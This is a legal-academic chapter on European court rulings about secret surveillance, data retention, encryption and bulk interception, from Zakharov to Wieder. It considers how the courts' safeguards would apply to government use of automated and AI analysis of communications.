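The surveillance cases come closest to examining a machine's design in their treatment of Russia's Order no. 70. Russia's Supreme Court had treated the order as technical rather than legal, and the ministry had published it in a specialist magazine. The European Court of Human Rights held that the technical annexes had to be accessible to the public because they could affect users' rights, but it did not pursue the point because the text was available in a private online database. The same reasoning could apply to an algorithm's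 specification if it determines what officials can do with people's data. Requiring logs would also be useful for algorithms, though a record of whom a program flagged would not necessarily show why.

The Court examined how the rules worked in practice as well as what they said. Notes from Russian district courts showed that security agencies often sent no supporting material with their requests and that the judges there never asked for it. Zakharov also produced court orders that had approved interceptions retrospectively. The government had to show that supervision worked in practice, but it did not submit a single inspection report. This approach was stricter than the assumption of good faith in *Klass*, but it depended on documents that had happened to come to light. The Court did not inspect the equipment or commission a test of it.

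Judge Dedov, elected in respect of Russia, voted to find a violation but criticised reviewing laws in the abstract. He wrote that the Court had approved Germany's safeguards in *Klass* and the United Kingdom's in *Kennedy*, and that both countries had since become involved in surveillance scandals. He said an abstract review was more like an expert report than a judgment. He wanted the Court to establish actual interference in individual cases, and was confident that victims would find out sooner or later that they had been watched.

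His examples are a better argument against relying on written rules than against hearing people who lack proof. If the Court had required proof of interception, it would have dismissed Zakharov's case without learning about the missing logs. Victims may eventually discover surveillance through a leak, but the right would protect very few of them if it depended on leaks.

Abstract review limits what an applicant can win. Zakharov asked for €9,000 in damages, and the government replied that the law had not affected him personally. By sixteen votes to one, with Judge Ziemele dissenting, the judges held that the finding of a violation was sufficient compensation, though they awarded him €40,000 in costs.

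The judges quoted several specialised instruments at length, including Convention 108, but used few of them in their reasoning. They noted the Committee of Ministers' 1987 recommendation on police data when they considered notification. When they considered access to calls, they contrasted Russian practice with a 1995 resolution of the Council of the European Union, which set out what police forces needed from phone companies. The resolution showed that European police could work within the terms of an authorisation, although it was not a human rights text and Russia was not an EU member.

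### New technology and strict necessity

*Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* followed in January 2016. The two applicants worked for an organisation that criticised the Hungarian government. A counter-terrorism unit within the police could secretly search homes, open mail and monitor electronic communications with permission from the Minister of Justice rather than a judge. The unit's request could name a person or merely describe "a range of persons", which the judges thought could include anyone in Hungary. The judges accepted both applicants as victims because the law affected everyone who used communications and gave people no independent body to complain to.

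The government argued that a minister was better placed than a judge to assess threats to national security, but the judges answered that a politically responsible minister could not provide the necessary guarantees. They also tightened the test of necessity. Secret surveillance had to be strictly necessary both for the general purpose of safeguarding democratic institutions and for obtaining vital intelligence in an individual operation. *Klass* had already used the words "strictly necessary" about the general purpose. For the stricter reading, the judges also pointed to a 2014 Luxembourg judgment on stored communications records and to a report by a UN Special Rapporteur, an independent expert on freedom of expression. The two outside sources helped raise the standard that a government had to meet, although neither was binding on Hungary in a case under the Convention.

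The judges were also worried that governments could now use technology to collect data automatically and in bulk, and build detailed profiles of people's private lives. They said the guarantees needed strengthening to deal with this, but did not say how, because Hungarian law did not meet even the existing ones.

### Applying the safeguards to automated analysis

Two of the Weber safeguards are easy to apply to software that searches communications for suspects. A statute can restrict the software's use to serious offences, and it can control which agencies receive the results. A judge can check both rules without understanding how the program works.

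Time limits and erasure rules are harder to apply to AI. Even if Parliament requires an agency to switch off a program after six months and delete the communications it analysed, a model trained on those communications may retain patterns from them. Scores and lists of suspects may also remain in other files. The safeguards would need to cover the model, scores and lists as well as the recordings, but the surveillance judgments up to 2016 did not decide whether they do.

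The requirement to define categories of people is the hardest to apply to software. In traditional tapping, the police have a suspect before they listen. Software may search everyone's data to find suspects, so the law can define whose data are searched but not whom the software will flag. *Zakharov* required the authority approving an interception to be able to verify a reasonable suspicion, based on facts, against the person concerned. These cases did not decide whether a high score from a program counts as such a fact, and an official who does not know how the program arrived at the score can hardly verify it.

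None of the six safeguards mentions error rates, so a statute could meet them all and still permit a program that flags mostly innocent people. The omission mattered less for phone tapping, because a recording preserves what people said, even if an officer misunderstands it or taps the wrong line. A program that infers who is dangerous can be wrong about people even when their data are accurate. Suppose a security service analyses the call records of ten million people to find 100 members of a terrorist network. If the program detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will belong to the network.

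A duty to test software would fit most naturally under the procedure for examining and using data. In *Zakharov*, however, the judges mainly considered under that heading whether officials stored the material securely and restricted access to it. They quoted the 1987 recommendation's principle that police should, as far as possible, store only accurate data, but did not make accuracy a condition of lawful interception. Accuracy does appear elsewhere in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, whose guide to data protection lists it among the requirements of necessity. That requirement concerns the correctness of stored information rather than the reliability of a prediction.

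An applicant could make a stronger argument from *Szabó and Vissy*. A program that is nearly always wrong about the people it flags is hard to defend as strictly necessary to obtain vital intelligence. Following *Zakharov*, she could add that the government must show its supervision works in practice, and ask for the test results. The government might reply that the program only narrows the field and that analysts check every name before anyone acts on it. The judges would then need to know how many names the analysts reject and how often they catch the program's mistakes.

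## Data retention: two European courts and resistant governments, 2014–2024

A program that looks for suspects in call records needs stored records to search. Many European governments have required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications in case the authorities want them later, a practice called data retention. These records can include traffic data, which show who contacted whom, when and for how long, location data, which show roughly where a phone was, and subscriber data, which identify the customer. Retention laws usually don't cover the content of communications.

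Phone records can be revealing even when they don't include what was said. If a man phones an HIV clinic, then his sister, then a crisis line at two in the morning, anyone who sees the call log can guess what has happened. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, warned the European Commission that lawyers, doctors and journalists cannot honour their duty of confidentiality when companies log every contact and the police may see the log.

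Data retention covers the whole population and lets the police look back at months when they suspected nobody, whereas a phone tap captures only what a suspect says after it begins. Investigators value being able to look back, but because retention covers everyone, almost all the people whose data is kept are innocent. Computers can also sort and combine call records far more easily than recorded conversations.

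### From annulment to a general bar

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required member states to make companies store traffic and location data for six months to two years, for use against serious crime. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the national laws implementing it. Courts in both countries asked the Luxembourg Court whether the directive was valid.

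In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the Data Retention Directive invalid. The judges accepted that the directive served a legitimate aim and left the essence of privacy intact because companies did not store content. But it covered everyone, including people with no link to serious crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access. In its press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*, the court (2014) called the directive's interference with privacy "wide-ranging and particularly serious" and said it was not limited to what was strictly necessary. The judges took part of their standard of review from *S. and Marper*, a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights.

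After that ruling, the EU could not impose retention on those terms, but it was unclear whether a member state could. The judges had listed several defects without saying whether storing everyone's data was unlawful in itself or only when the controls on access were weak. The United Kingdom passed an emergency statute in July 2014 to continue retention. The day after the ruling, the phone company Tele2 told Sweden's regulator that it would stop storing records, and the regulator ordered it to resume.

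In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that national retention laws fell under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications and lets states make limited exceptions. Read with the EU Charter, the directive barred general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime, however good the controls on access. States could order only targeted retention, limited for instance to particular groups or places, and only to fight serious crime. The police normally needed prior approval from a court or independent body to see the data. On access, the court cited *Zakharov* and *Szabó and Vissy*.

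### Exceptions for some purposes and some data

The 2016 ruling concerned crime, and governments argued that national security was different. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (October 2020), on French and Belgian laws, the Luxembourg judges partly agreed. They graded the permissible purposes by how much each kind of record reveals:

| Records | When a state may order companies to store everyone's |
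|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | During a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, for a limited but renewable period, with review by a court or independent body |
| IP addresses assigned to the source of a connection | To fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security, for a limited period |
| Names and other details that identify subscribers | To fight any crime |

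Governments could still lawfully order targeted retention to fight serious crime, or a "quick freeze", which requires a company to preserve particular data it already holds. The judges also allowed automated analysis of everyone's records in some national security cases, on conditions that became a starting point for later rulings on algorithms.

The EU Court of Justice kept the exceptions narrow in two 2022 rulings. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, which arose from an Irish murder conviction, it refused to treat even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security. It also held that police could not investigate crime with records that companies had stored for national security. In *SpaceNet*, it applied the ban on general data retention to a German law, although the law's storage periods were only four and ten weeks.

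The Hadopi ruling, also called *La Quadrature du Net II*, followed on 30 April 2024. Hadopi was a French agency that pursued people who shared copyrighted films and music online. Copyright holders' agents collected file-sharers' IP addresses, and Hadopi asked internet providers for the names behind them. It sent warnings before referring persistent cases to prosecutors. Under the 2020 rule, a state could store everyone's IP addresses only for purposes more serious than pursuing file-sharers.

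The full Court, which sits only in exceptional cases, held that storing everyone's IP addresses is not always a serious interference, but becomes one when officials could combine the addresses with other records to reconstruct someone's private life. If the law requires a "genuinely watertight" separation of categories of data, a state may store everyone's IP addresses to fight any crime. The agency could learn most names without a judge's approval, but it needed independent approval before linking a person to files for a third time, because the files' titles together might reveal something sensitive about the person.

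An independent body must also regularly check the agency's data-processing system, including how effectively and reliably it detects offences. This condition matters for AI because it comes close to a duty to test software, a duty missing from the Weber safeguards.

Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament, report a dispute over how far this ruling reaches. Some lawyers think it changed the doctrine, while others think it is confined to its facts. One critic, Rojszczak, argues that the judges underestimated the authorities' ability to combine data and draw inferences. His objection grows stronger as software improves. Watertight separation depends on how the computer system works, so a court enforcing it must find out whether officials can link the databases, or infer from one what they are not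 allowed to look up in another.

### Strasbourg approaches the same position

The Strasbourg Court first dealt with the least revealing records. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), two applicants objected to a law that made phone companies store the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. The judges ruled six to one that there was no violation. They considered the interference limited and saw no consensus among European states about prepaid cards. Their view was consistent with the Luxembourg court's 2018 ruling in *Ministerio Fiscal* that police access to the names of SIM card holders is not a serious interference.

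*Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022) concerned traffic and location data, which Bulgarian companies had to store for six months. The judges held that access to such records requires essentially the same safeguards as secret surveillance, and that Bulgaria's safeguards were inadequate. They did not adopt the Luxembourg court's rule that storing everyone's records to fight crime is unlawful, whatever the safeguards. Ravarani notes a similar difference over interception, where the Strasbourg court, unlike the Luxembourg court, does not require limits by time, place or group, and instead asks whether there is reasonable suspicion or, more broadly, whether the interception is necessary.

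*Škoberne v. Slovenia* (February 2024) went further. Prosecutors had used stored phone records to help convict a former judge of taking bribes. Slovenia's Constitutional Court annulled the retention law in July 2014, after *Digital Rights Ireland*, but the criminal courts kept relying on records prosecutors had already obtained. The Strasbourg court held that because the original retention was general and indiscriminate, the later access and use also violated Article 8. The EU court's position thus reached the Strasbourg court partly through Slovenia's Constitutional Court.

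The judges reached that result while accepting that such records could be of considerable importance to the police, though they admitted that this "has not been demonstrated by any empirical data", as Mildebrath and González Vidal quote. The lack of data did not decide the case either way. A government defending an AI system might hope that judges will be as ready to assume that it works.

In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (May 2024), a leading Warsaw lawyer and four people from rights organisations challenged Polish surveillance law without proof that anyone had watched them. The judges accepted the complaint and found three violations, one of them concerning a requirement to store everyone's communications data for a year. They drew on a 2016 opinion in which the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had identified safeguards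 missing from the same legislation.

### Podchasov and the evidence on encryption

The most interesting borrowing came in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights judgment about the messaging app Telegram. Russian law required such services to store the content of all messages for six months and the related records for a year, and to give the authorities whatever was needed to decrypt messages.

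In July 2017 the FSB ordered Telegram to help it read the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. The six had switched on "secret chats", which use end-to-end encryption. The decryption key stays on the recipient's device, so Telegram cannot read the messages. Telegram refused, saying it could comply only by creating a backdoor that weakened encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, an ordinary user, challenged the order with 34 others. The Russian courts replied that the order did not affect the challengers.

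The Strasbourg judges had little difficulty with storage and access. They were "struck by the extremely broad duty of retention", and the security services had the same direct access that the Court had condemned in *Zakharov*. Decryption was harder because Podchasov was not one of the six people whose chats Telegram had to unlock. Whether the duty affected him depended on whether Telegram could technically unlock those chats without weakening the security of everyone else's.

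The judges considered Telegram's statements to the Russian courts and explanations of encryption from Privacy International and another campaign group, but did not commission an expert. They found support in a 2022 report by the UN human rights office and a 2022 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities on a proposed law against child sexual abuse material. Russia offered nothing to refute this evidence, so the judges accepted that the duty affected every user.

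When the judges considered proportionality, they cited the two documents again, on the value of encryption for privacy and free expression and on the dangers of weakening it. Russia argued that terrorists had coordinated attacks through secret chats. The judges accepted that encryption can help criminals, but pointed to a 2016 statement in which Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency described alternatives such as undercover operations and examining seized devices. They concluded that a duty that risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users was disproportionate.

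None of these documents bound Russia, which was never in the EU. The judges used them largely as expert evidence about what a technology does and what happens if a state interferes with it. An applicant in an AI case could use technical standards and official reports in the same way. But the method is fragile, because the judges qualified their technical findings with "apparently" and "allegedly", and a government with competent experts would be much harder to rebut.

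The judgment's conclusion borrows from the Luxembourg Court. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about data transfers to the United States, that court had held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. The Strasbourg judges quoted this passage among the background materials and repeated it almost word for word in their conclusion, without citing it there. They added the phrase "and without sufficient safeguards", so a government could still argue that generalised access might be lawful with stronger safeguards. The judges also applied Convention 108's rules against excessive data and unlimited storage without citing that convention. They cited *S. and Marper*, in which the Strasbourg Court had adopted those rules.

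Russia had left the Convention in 2022, so the ruling was unlikely to change Russian law. A Verfassungsblog commentary, *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024), treats the ruling as a message to other European governments that were considering backdoors.

### How governments and national courts answered

The most elaborate resistance came from France. The French government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to disregard the 2020 ruling, arguing that the Luxembourg Court had exceeded its powers. In *French Data Network* (April 2021), the Conseil declined to judge whether the Luxembourg Court had done so. But it held that the French Constitution remained supreme, and that it would set aside an EU rule that left constitutional aims such as public order without effective protection.

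The Conseil then avoided that conflict. It agreed that France could not store everyone's traffic and location data to fight ordinary crime, but accepted that the terrorist threat justified storing the same data for national security, provided the government regularly reassessed the threat. Investigators of serious crime could then access those records through a quick freeze order. France rewrote its legislation in 2021 and kept general retention.

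Landerer, whom Mildebrath and González Vidal cite, calls this "creatively exploiting" the national security exception, because French prosecutors have continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994. The quick freeze is even harder to reconcile with the EU Court of Justice's case law after its 2022 ruling in an Irish case, which barred using records kept for national security to fight crime. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, has nonetheless also accepted the system.

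Other states rewrote their laws to provide for targeted retention. The campaign network European Digital Rights argues that the results in Belgium and Denmark are general retention "in disguise". Italy allows storage for six years in organised crime and terrorism cases, and its Court of Cassation has repeatedly upheld this as proportionate. Two years after *Pietrzak*, Poland still required a year's storage and did not limit access to serious crime, though it had suggested it would consider reforms. In contrast, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands had no general retention duty for criminal investigations by mid-2026 (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026, *Towards new EU data retention rules*).

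Weak enforcement by the European Commission was part of the problem. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to take legal action against states that had kept laws implementing the annulled directive. In 2025 digital rights groups were still urging the Commission to act against non-compliant states.

Germany is an example of how the Hadopi ruling changed the politics of data retention. It has had no mandatory retention of traffic data in force since 2010, and the previous government preferred the quick freeze. The current government has proposed making internet providers store everyone's IP addresses for three months. Kurmann (*Sicherheit versus Freiheit*, 2026) describes this as the country's third attempt at data retention. Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung*,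 2026). In mid-November, Piratenpartei Deutschland was still urging parliament to reject it (*Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026).

### A second EU retention law?

The Commission is considering a replacement for the 2006 directive. It and most member states believe that the 2024 ruling made such a law possible again, according to heise online's *Data Retention*. The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *Time to revisit data retention?* that the Commission's 2025 call for evidence drew more than 5,000 responses, many strongly opposed. The Commission had suggested that it might present a proposal by mid-2026, but in July González Vidal and Mildebrath wrote that its impact assessment had not appeared and that at least one influential government had reservations.

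Fifteen governments that answered a Council survey in 2025 considered targeted retention insufficient. Their practical objection has some merit, because the police cannot know in advance whose records they will need. Many would rather limit the types of data, the storage period and access. But in *Tele2*, the Court of Justice had already rejected strict access rules as a substitute for limits on storage.

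The evidence that retention helps is thin. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police forces could not supply reliable figures on how often stored records had been decisive. An academic study published in 2026, covering 11 member states from 2000 to 2019, found that crime fell at least a year after retention began, apparently through deterrence rather than arrests. If so, the benefit comes from people's feeling that the state may be watching them, a feeling the Luxembourg judges counted among the harms in 2014.

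Figures on the age of the data police request are more useful for setting retention limits. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2011 evaluation in which about 70% of requested data was no more than three months old, and about 90% no more than six. Italy's six-year retention period looks excessive by comparison, although requests for older data may include some from the most complex investigations.

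### Whether the line held

From 2016 to 2024, the Luxembourg Court rejected every challenge to its ban on storing everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Its judges knew the practical objections, since about 20 governments had submitted observations in the most important cases, according to a French Senate committee. The national security exception was not clearly a retreat, because *Tele2* had concerned crime. In *Škoberne*, the Strasbourg Court moved towards Luxembourg's position.

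But the rule on IP addresses did change. In 2020 the judges allowed general storage only for serious purposes, and in 2024 they allowed it for fighting copyright infringement, under the same directive and Charter. This does not prove that they gave in to pressure, since they had their own reason: an IP address may be the only lead when someone commits an offence entirely online. They also attached strict conditions.

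The next Luxembourg ruling, on five challenges to Belgium's 2022 retention law, will be a better test. In September 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed extending the Hadopi reasoning to all traffic and location data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his view that states could store everyone's records if watertight separation prevented officials from combining them and drawing precise conclusions about private lives. He would still find several Belgian rules unlawful, partly because Belgium did not require such separation and let companies decide some of what they stored. The EU's data protection board had earlier insisted that Hadopi cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data.

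His opinion does not bind the judges. If they follow it, governments will recover much of what they lost in *Tele2*, provided they can keep the databases separate. Some governments never lost it in practice. Before *Digital Rights Ireland*, French companies were storing everyone's traffic data for a year, and they were still doing so a decade later.

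## Bulk interception and the turn to procedural safeguards, 2018–2023

Under data retention laws, phone and internet companies keep the records until the authorities ask for them. In bulk interception, an intelligence agency copies the traffic itself, including what people wrote and said, often from the undersea cables that carry the internet between countries. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, indicated that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ was doing this on a huge scale under the codename Tempora.

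Campaign groups, journalists and others brought three cases against the United Kingdom. Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish legal foundation, had already challenged Sweden's interception law in July 2008, before the law came into force. The Grand Chamber of the Strasbourg Court decided the British and Swedish cases on 25 May 2021. Both governments lost, but the Court held that the Convention does not forbid bulk interception.

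### How bulk interception works

Software splits an email into packets, which may take different routes across the internet, depending on which are quickest and cheapest at the time. The world's cables contain about 100,000 channels, known as bearers, and nobody can predict which of them will carry a particular message. The British government argued that GCHQ therefore had to intercept everything on selected bearers to obtain even a small proportion of a foreign suspect's messages.

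In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights described bulk interception in four stages. First, the agency collects the traffic and may discard types unlikely to interest it. Computers then filter the rest with selectors, or search terms. A "strong" selector, such as an email address, picks out a known target, while a complex query combines several criteria and can reveal people the agency had never heard of. In the third stage, an analyst reads some of the results. Finally, the agency stores what it wants, writes reports and may share the material with other agencies at home or abroad.

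GCHQ ran two filtering systems. One compared the traffic on a very small percentage of bearers with a list of simple selectors and discarded whatever did not match. The other, which covered even fewer bearers, removed the least promising material, ran complex queries on the rest and indexed the results. Analysts could open only the indexed items.

### The 2018 judgments

Chambers had first decided the two cases in 2018, using the six Weber safeguards. In June, one chamber unanimously approved the Swedish system. In September, another held by a majority that the British system violated Article 8, because oversight of the selectors was poor and communications data (traffic and location records) had too little protection. It did not require a body independent of the government to authorise interception.

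The Swedish foundation and two of the three groups of British applicants asked the Grand Chamber to rehear their cases, although the British applicants had won on this point. The Grand Chamber reversed the earlier result and ruled against Sweden. It ruled against the United Kingdom again, but for different reasons.

### Safeguards at every stage

The Grand Chamber held that the decision to run a bulk interception system falls within a state's margin of appreciation. It accepted that such systems are vital for finding unknown threats, partly because Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation had studied a great deal of secret material and concluded that no combination of other methods could replace them. However, a state has a narrower margin in how it operates such a system, and it must have safeguards.

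The judges held that Article 8 applies from the moment of collection, rejecting the British government's argument that interception mattered only when the system selected a message for possible examination. Until then, the government said, the message sat for a few days at most in an "amorphous soup" of data. The judges held that the intrusion grows at each stage. Collecting messages and immediately discarding them is not particularly serious, while safeguards are most needed when the agency analyses information about a particular person or an analyst reads the content. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out that the judges thereby stopped treating access to the data as a separate interference.

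Two of the six older safeguards did not fit bulk interception. A law cannot usefully list the offences and categories of people that justify interception when the agency copies whole channels to look for threats it does not yet know about. The judges also considered the reasonable suspicion requirement "less germane", because bulk interception is mainly preventive.

The judges instead required end-to-end safeguards. The authorities must assess at each stage whether the next step is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset. Independent bodies must supervise the operation while it runs and review it afterwards, and the agency must keep detailed records to make that supervision and review possible.

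The authorising body must know the purpose of the operation, the bearers the agency is likely to use and the types of selectors. The judges did not require a list of every selector, because GCHQ used many thousands and sometimes changed them quickly. But for a strong selector linked to an identifiable person, the agency must record its reasons, and someone else inside the agency must check them before anyone uses the selector.

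The Court then asks whether national law clearly defines eight matters. It applied the same test to the Swedish system in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021).

| What the law must define | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for bulk interception | Fairly broad, so other safeguards had to compensate | No shortcoming |
| 2. When the agency may intercept a person's communications | Clear enough | No shortcoming |
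| 3. How the agency obtains authorisation | Inadequate | No shortcoming |
| 4. How it selects, examines and uses material | Adequate, except for the control of selectors and a vague ministerial certificate | No shortcoming |
| 5. Precautions when sharing material | Adequate | No duty to consider individuals' privacy before sending material abroad |
| 6. Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Adequate, but the law should state the actual storage periods | No clear rule on destroying material without personal data |
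| 7. Independent supervision | Effective | No shortcoming |
| 8. Independent review afterwards | Robust | One body had two conflicting roles and gave no reasoned decisions |

The judges consider the eight answers together in what they call a global assessment, so strength on one point can make up for weakness on another.

### What each state got wrong

The British system was weakest at the start of the interception process. A minister issued the warrants, but the applications did not say what categories of selectors GCHQ would use, so the minister could not judge whether they were proportionate. To add a selector, even a particular person's email address, an analyst only had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and type an explanation, without anyone's prior approval. The minister's certificate, which was meant to limit what analysts could read, used descriptions as general as "material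 providing intelligence on terrorism".

Later checks were much better. In 2016 the Interception of Communications Commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal could see secret documents and order records to be destroyed. The judges praised both bodies but unanimously held that these later checks did not make up for the ones missing at the beginning.

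Sweden's signals intelligence agency, by contrast, needed a permit from a special court. The permit specified the bearers and the selectors or categories of selectors the agency could use. A representative attended the hearings to argue for privacy interests. The agency could use selectors tied to a particular person only if doing so was of exceptional importance.

The Swedish defects came later in the process. Nothing required the agency to weigh people's privacy before passing intelligence to foreign partners. There was also no rule on destroying material that contained no personal data, which mattered because Article 8 also protects the correspondence of organisations such as the applicant. The Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate both supervised the agency and carried out checks requested by individuals, so it might have to assess its own supervision. It also did not give people reasoned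 decisions. The Grand Chamber found a violation by fifteen votes to two.

Journalists received stronger protection. Before an agency uses a selector connected to a journalist, a judge or similar independent body must decide whether "an overriding requirement in the public interest" justifies the search and whether a less intrusive measure would do. An agency that accidentally finds confidential journalistic material needs the same approval to keep storing and examining it. British law required neither approval, so the United Kingdom also violated Article 10, which protects freedom of expression.

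The British government won on the complaint about intelligence it received from the United States. The judges held, by twelve votes to five, that its rules on requesting such material were clear and prevented agencies from using foreign partners to evade British law. Because Britain had an effective remedy, the applicants had to show under *Zakharov* that they were potentially at risk. They met this test because the Investigatory Powers Tribunal had already confirmed that GCHQ had intercepted and kept communications of at least two of them.

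The Grand Chamber's treatment of communications data was more mixed. It said that collecting such data in bulk is not necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, and it required the same safeguards, though not identical rules. But it allowed GCHQ to keep unselected communications data for several months and gave little weight to the lack of a ministerial check on searches for people in Britain, a gap that had troubled the 2018 chamber.

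### The outside sources the judges used and left aside

The most influential specialised instrument in *Big Brother Watch* was a non-binding report by the Venice Commission on the oversight of signals intelligence. The judges cited it for the view that the main intrusion occurs when agencies process or open stored data, and for the importance of authorisation and oversight. They also cited it as evidence that bulk interception is valuable.

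Luxembourg's rulings had much less effect. The Grand Chamber summarised several at length, including *Digital Rights Ireland*, *Schrems* and *Privacy International*. In *Privacy International*, the Luxembourg Court held in October 2020 that EU law did not let the United Kingdom order phone companies to hand everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. Norway, intervening in the Strasbourg case, had urged the judges not to import concepts from these rulings. It argued that nineteen Council of Europe states were outside the EU, that the EU Charter has a separate right to data protection, and that Luxembourg uses a stricter test of necessity.

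The judges did not answer Norway directly, but in their own assessment of bulk interception they cited none of the Luxembourg rulings and adopted neither the ban on indiscriminate transfers nor the strict necessity test. In *Szabó and Vissy*, by contrast, a Luxembourg ruling had helped to raise the Strasbourg standard.

The Strasbourg judges relied on EU law to decide a separate complaint about how British authorities obtained communications data from phone companies. The government had conceded in a British court that similar provisions in a newer statute violated EU law, because they did not limit access to cases of serious crime or require independent approval. EU law took priority over British law at the time, so the judges held that the older scheme was not "in accordance with the law". They did not need to decide whether the Convention itself imposed those two conditions. An applicant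 in an EU country could use the same argument if a government's AI system violated the EU's AI Act, but it would not help applicants in countries where the AI standard they rely on has no force in national law.

The judges also gave little weight to how few states used bulk interception. *Centrum för rättvisa* lists seven of the Council of Europe's then 47 members as officially using it: Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In *S. and Marper*, the Court had narrowed the United Kingdom's margin of appreciation because no other member state shared its practice. The comparison is not exact, because the other forty states may have wanted to use bulk interception but lacked the money or the cables, and some may have used it in secret. Still, seven states are weak evidence of common ground in favour of the practice.

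Judge Pinto de Albuquerque of Portugal listed more than a dozen international documents that he thought the majority had ignored, including a 2016 memorandum by the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights on British surveillance.

### Does better procedure limit surveillance?

Many commentators thought the applicants had lost the larger argument. ECHR Blog's *Guest Post on Big Brother Watch and Others v UK* (2021) calls the ruling at best a Pyrrhic victory and quotes the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who called it a "permanent normalisation of mass surveillance in human rights terms". Klamberg reached a similar view of the Swedish case in Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021). Zalnieriute's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021), also on Verfassungsblog, says the Court set a standard grounded in "procedural fetishism",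 endorsing bulk surveillance as legal while regulating how agencies carry it out.

Pinto de Albuquerque voted to find the main violations but rejected the Court's reasoning. He thought the government's argument was circular: it said bulk interception could not require reasonable suspicion because it was untargeted, and it was untargeted because it did not require reasonable suspicion. The Independent's *Judge warns of electronic 'Big Brother' across Europe* quotes his conclusion that the Court had "opened the gates" to such a system.

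The majority wrote that states have a legitimate need to keep intelligence methods secret, so the Court had to assess these systems on limited information, by looking for safeguards against abuse. On this view, the Court can at least make sure that someone independent sees what the agencies do. Watt (2021), in *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance*, says that the ruling condones mass surveillance, but also that it set new procedural safeguards for the first time. Centrum för rättvisa, the foundation that won the Swedish case, was content with safeguards and called the two judgments a major milestone. Its head, Fredrik Bergman, said that surveillance played "a vital role in keeping us safe" but needed robust safeguards.

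The defects found in the two countries support much of the criticism. The United Kingdom could fix its three main failings by having an independent body approve warrants, describing categories of selectors in the applications, and having a second official check selectors linked to individuals. GCHQ could still copy the same traffic from the same cables. Sweden could write a deletion rule, weigh privacy before sharing material, and reorganise its inspectorate, and still intercept as many messages as before.

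A procedural safeguard can stop a search if the person applying it has a clear test for refusing. The rule for journalists provides one, because a judge who sees no overriding public interest must refuse. For everyone else, an official need only confirm that the selector is necessary and proportionate. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak argued in a separate opinion that checking a search in advance protects very little if the criteria are vague. They would have let an agency single out someone's messages only if it could show an objective observer that the person might be involved in activities against a specific national security interest, or in contact with people who were. They also wanted a judge, rather than a colleague of the analyst, to decide.

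They also objected to the global assessment because it allows a government to offset a missing minimum safeguard with something else. In these cases, neither Britain's respected tribunal nor Sweden's special court made up for the missing safeguards, but the judges left themselves free to accept such an offset in future.

The defence from secrecy has two weaknesses. First, judges did not need to know GCHQ's secrets to propose or impose limits. The three judges proposed a limit on whose messages it could single out, and the Luxembourg judges forbade indiscriminate transfers in *Privacy International*. Second, the Grand Chamber could have asked for more information. Pinto de Albuquerque complained that the government had not disclosed how many selectors or bearers it used and that the Court had not insisted. In *Zakharov*, the same Court had counted it against Russia that the government failed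 to produce inspection reports.

The defenders have a point about enforcement. An outside court can readily check whether warrant applications listed categories of selectors, but it would struggle to check whether GCHQ's thousands of searches really concerned dangerous people. A firm limit can also leave a practice in place, as when France kept general data retention under the national security exception.

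### People in other countries

Agencies mostly use bulk interception to watch people abroad, but the Convention obliges states to protect the rights only of people within their jurisdiction. The British government did not dispute jurisdiction in *Big Brother Watch*, but it did in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023).

Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian security researcher living in Berlin, suspected that British agencies had intercepted their communications. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused to examine their complaints, holding that the United Kingdom owed no duty under Article 8 to people outside its territory. In Strasbourg, the government argued that any interference with their private lives occurred where they were rather than where GCHQ was.

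A chamber unanimously rejected this. It held that the interference with the privacy of communications takes place where the agency intercepts, searches, examines and uses them, which in this case was the United Kingdom. The judges compared it to a search of someone's home while they are abroad, which would clearly fall within the jurisdiction of the state that carried it out. They then found a violation for the reasons given in *Big Brother Watch*.

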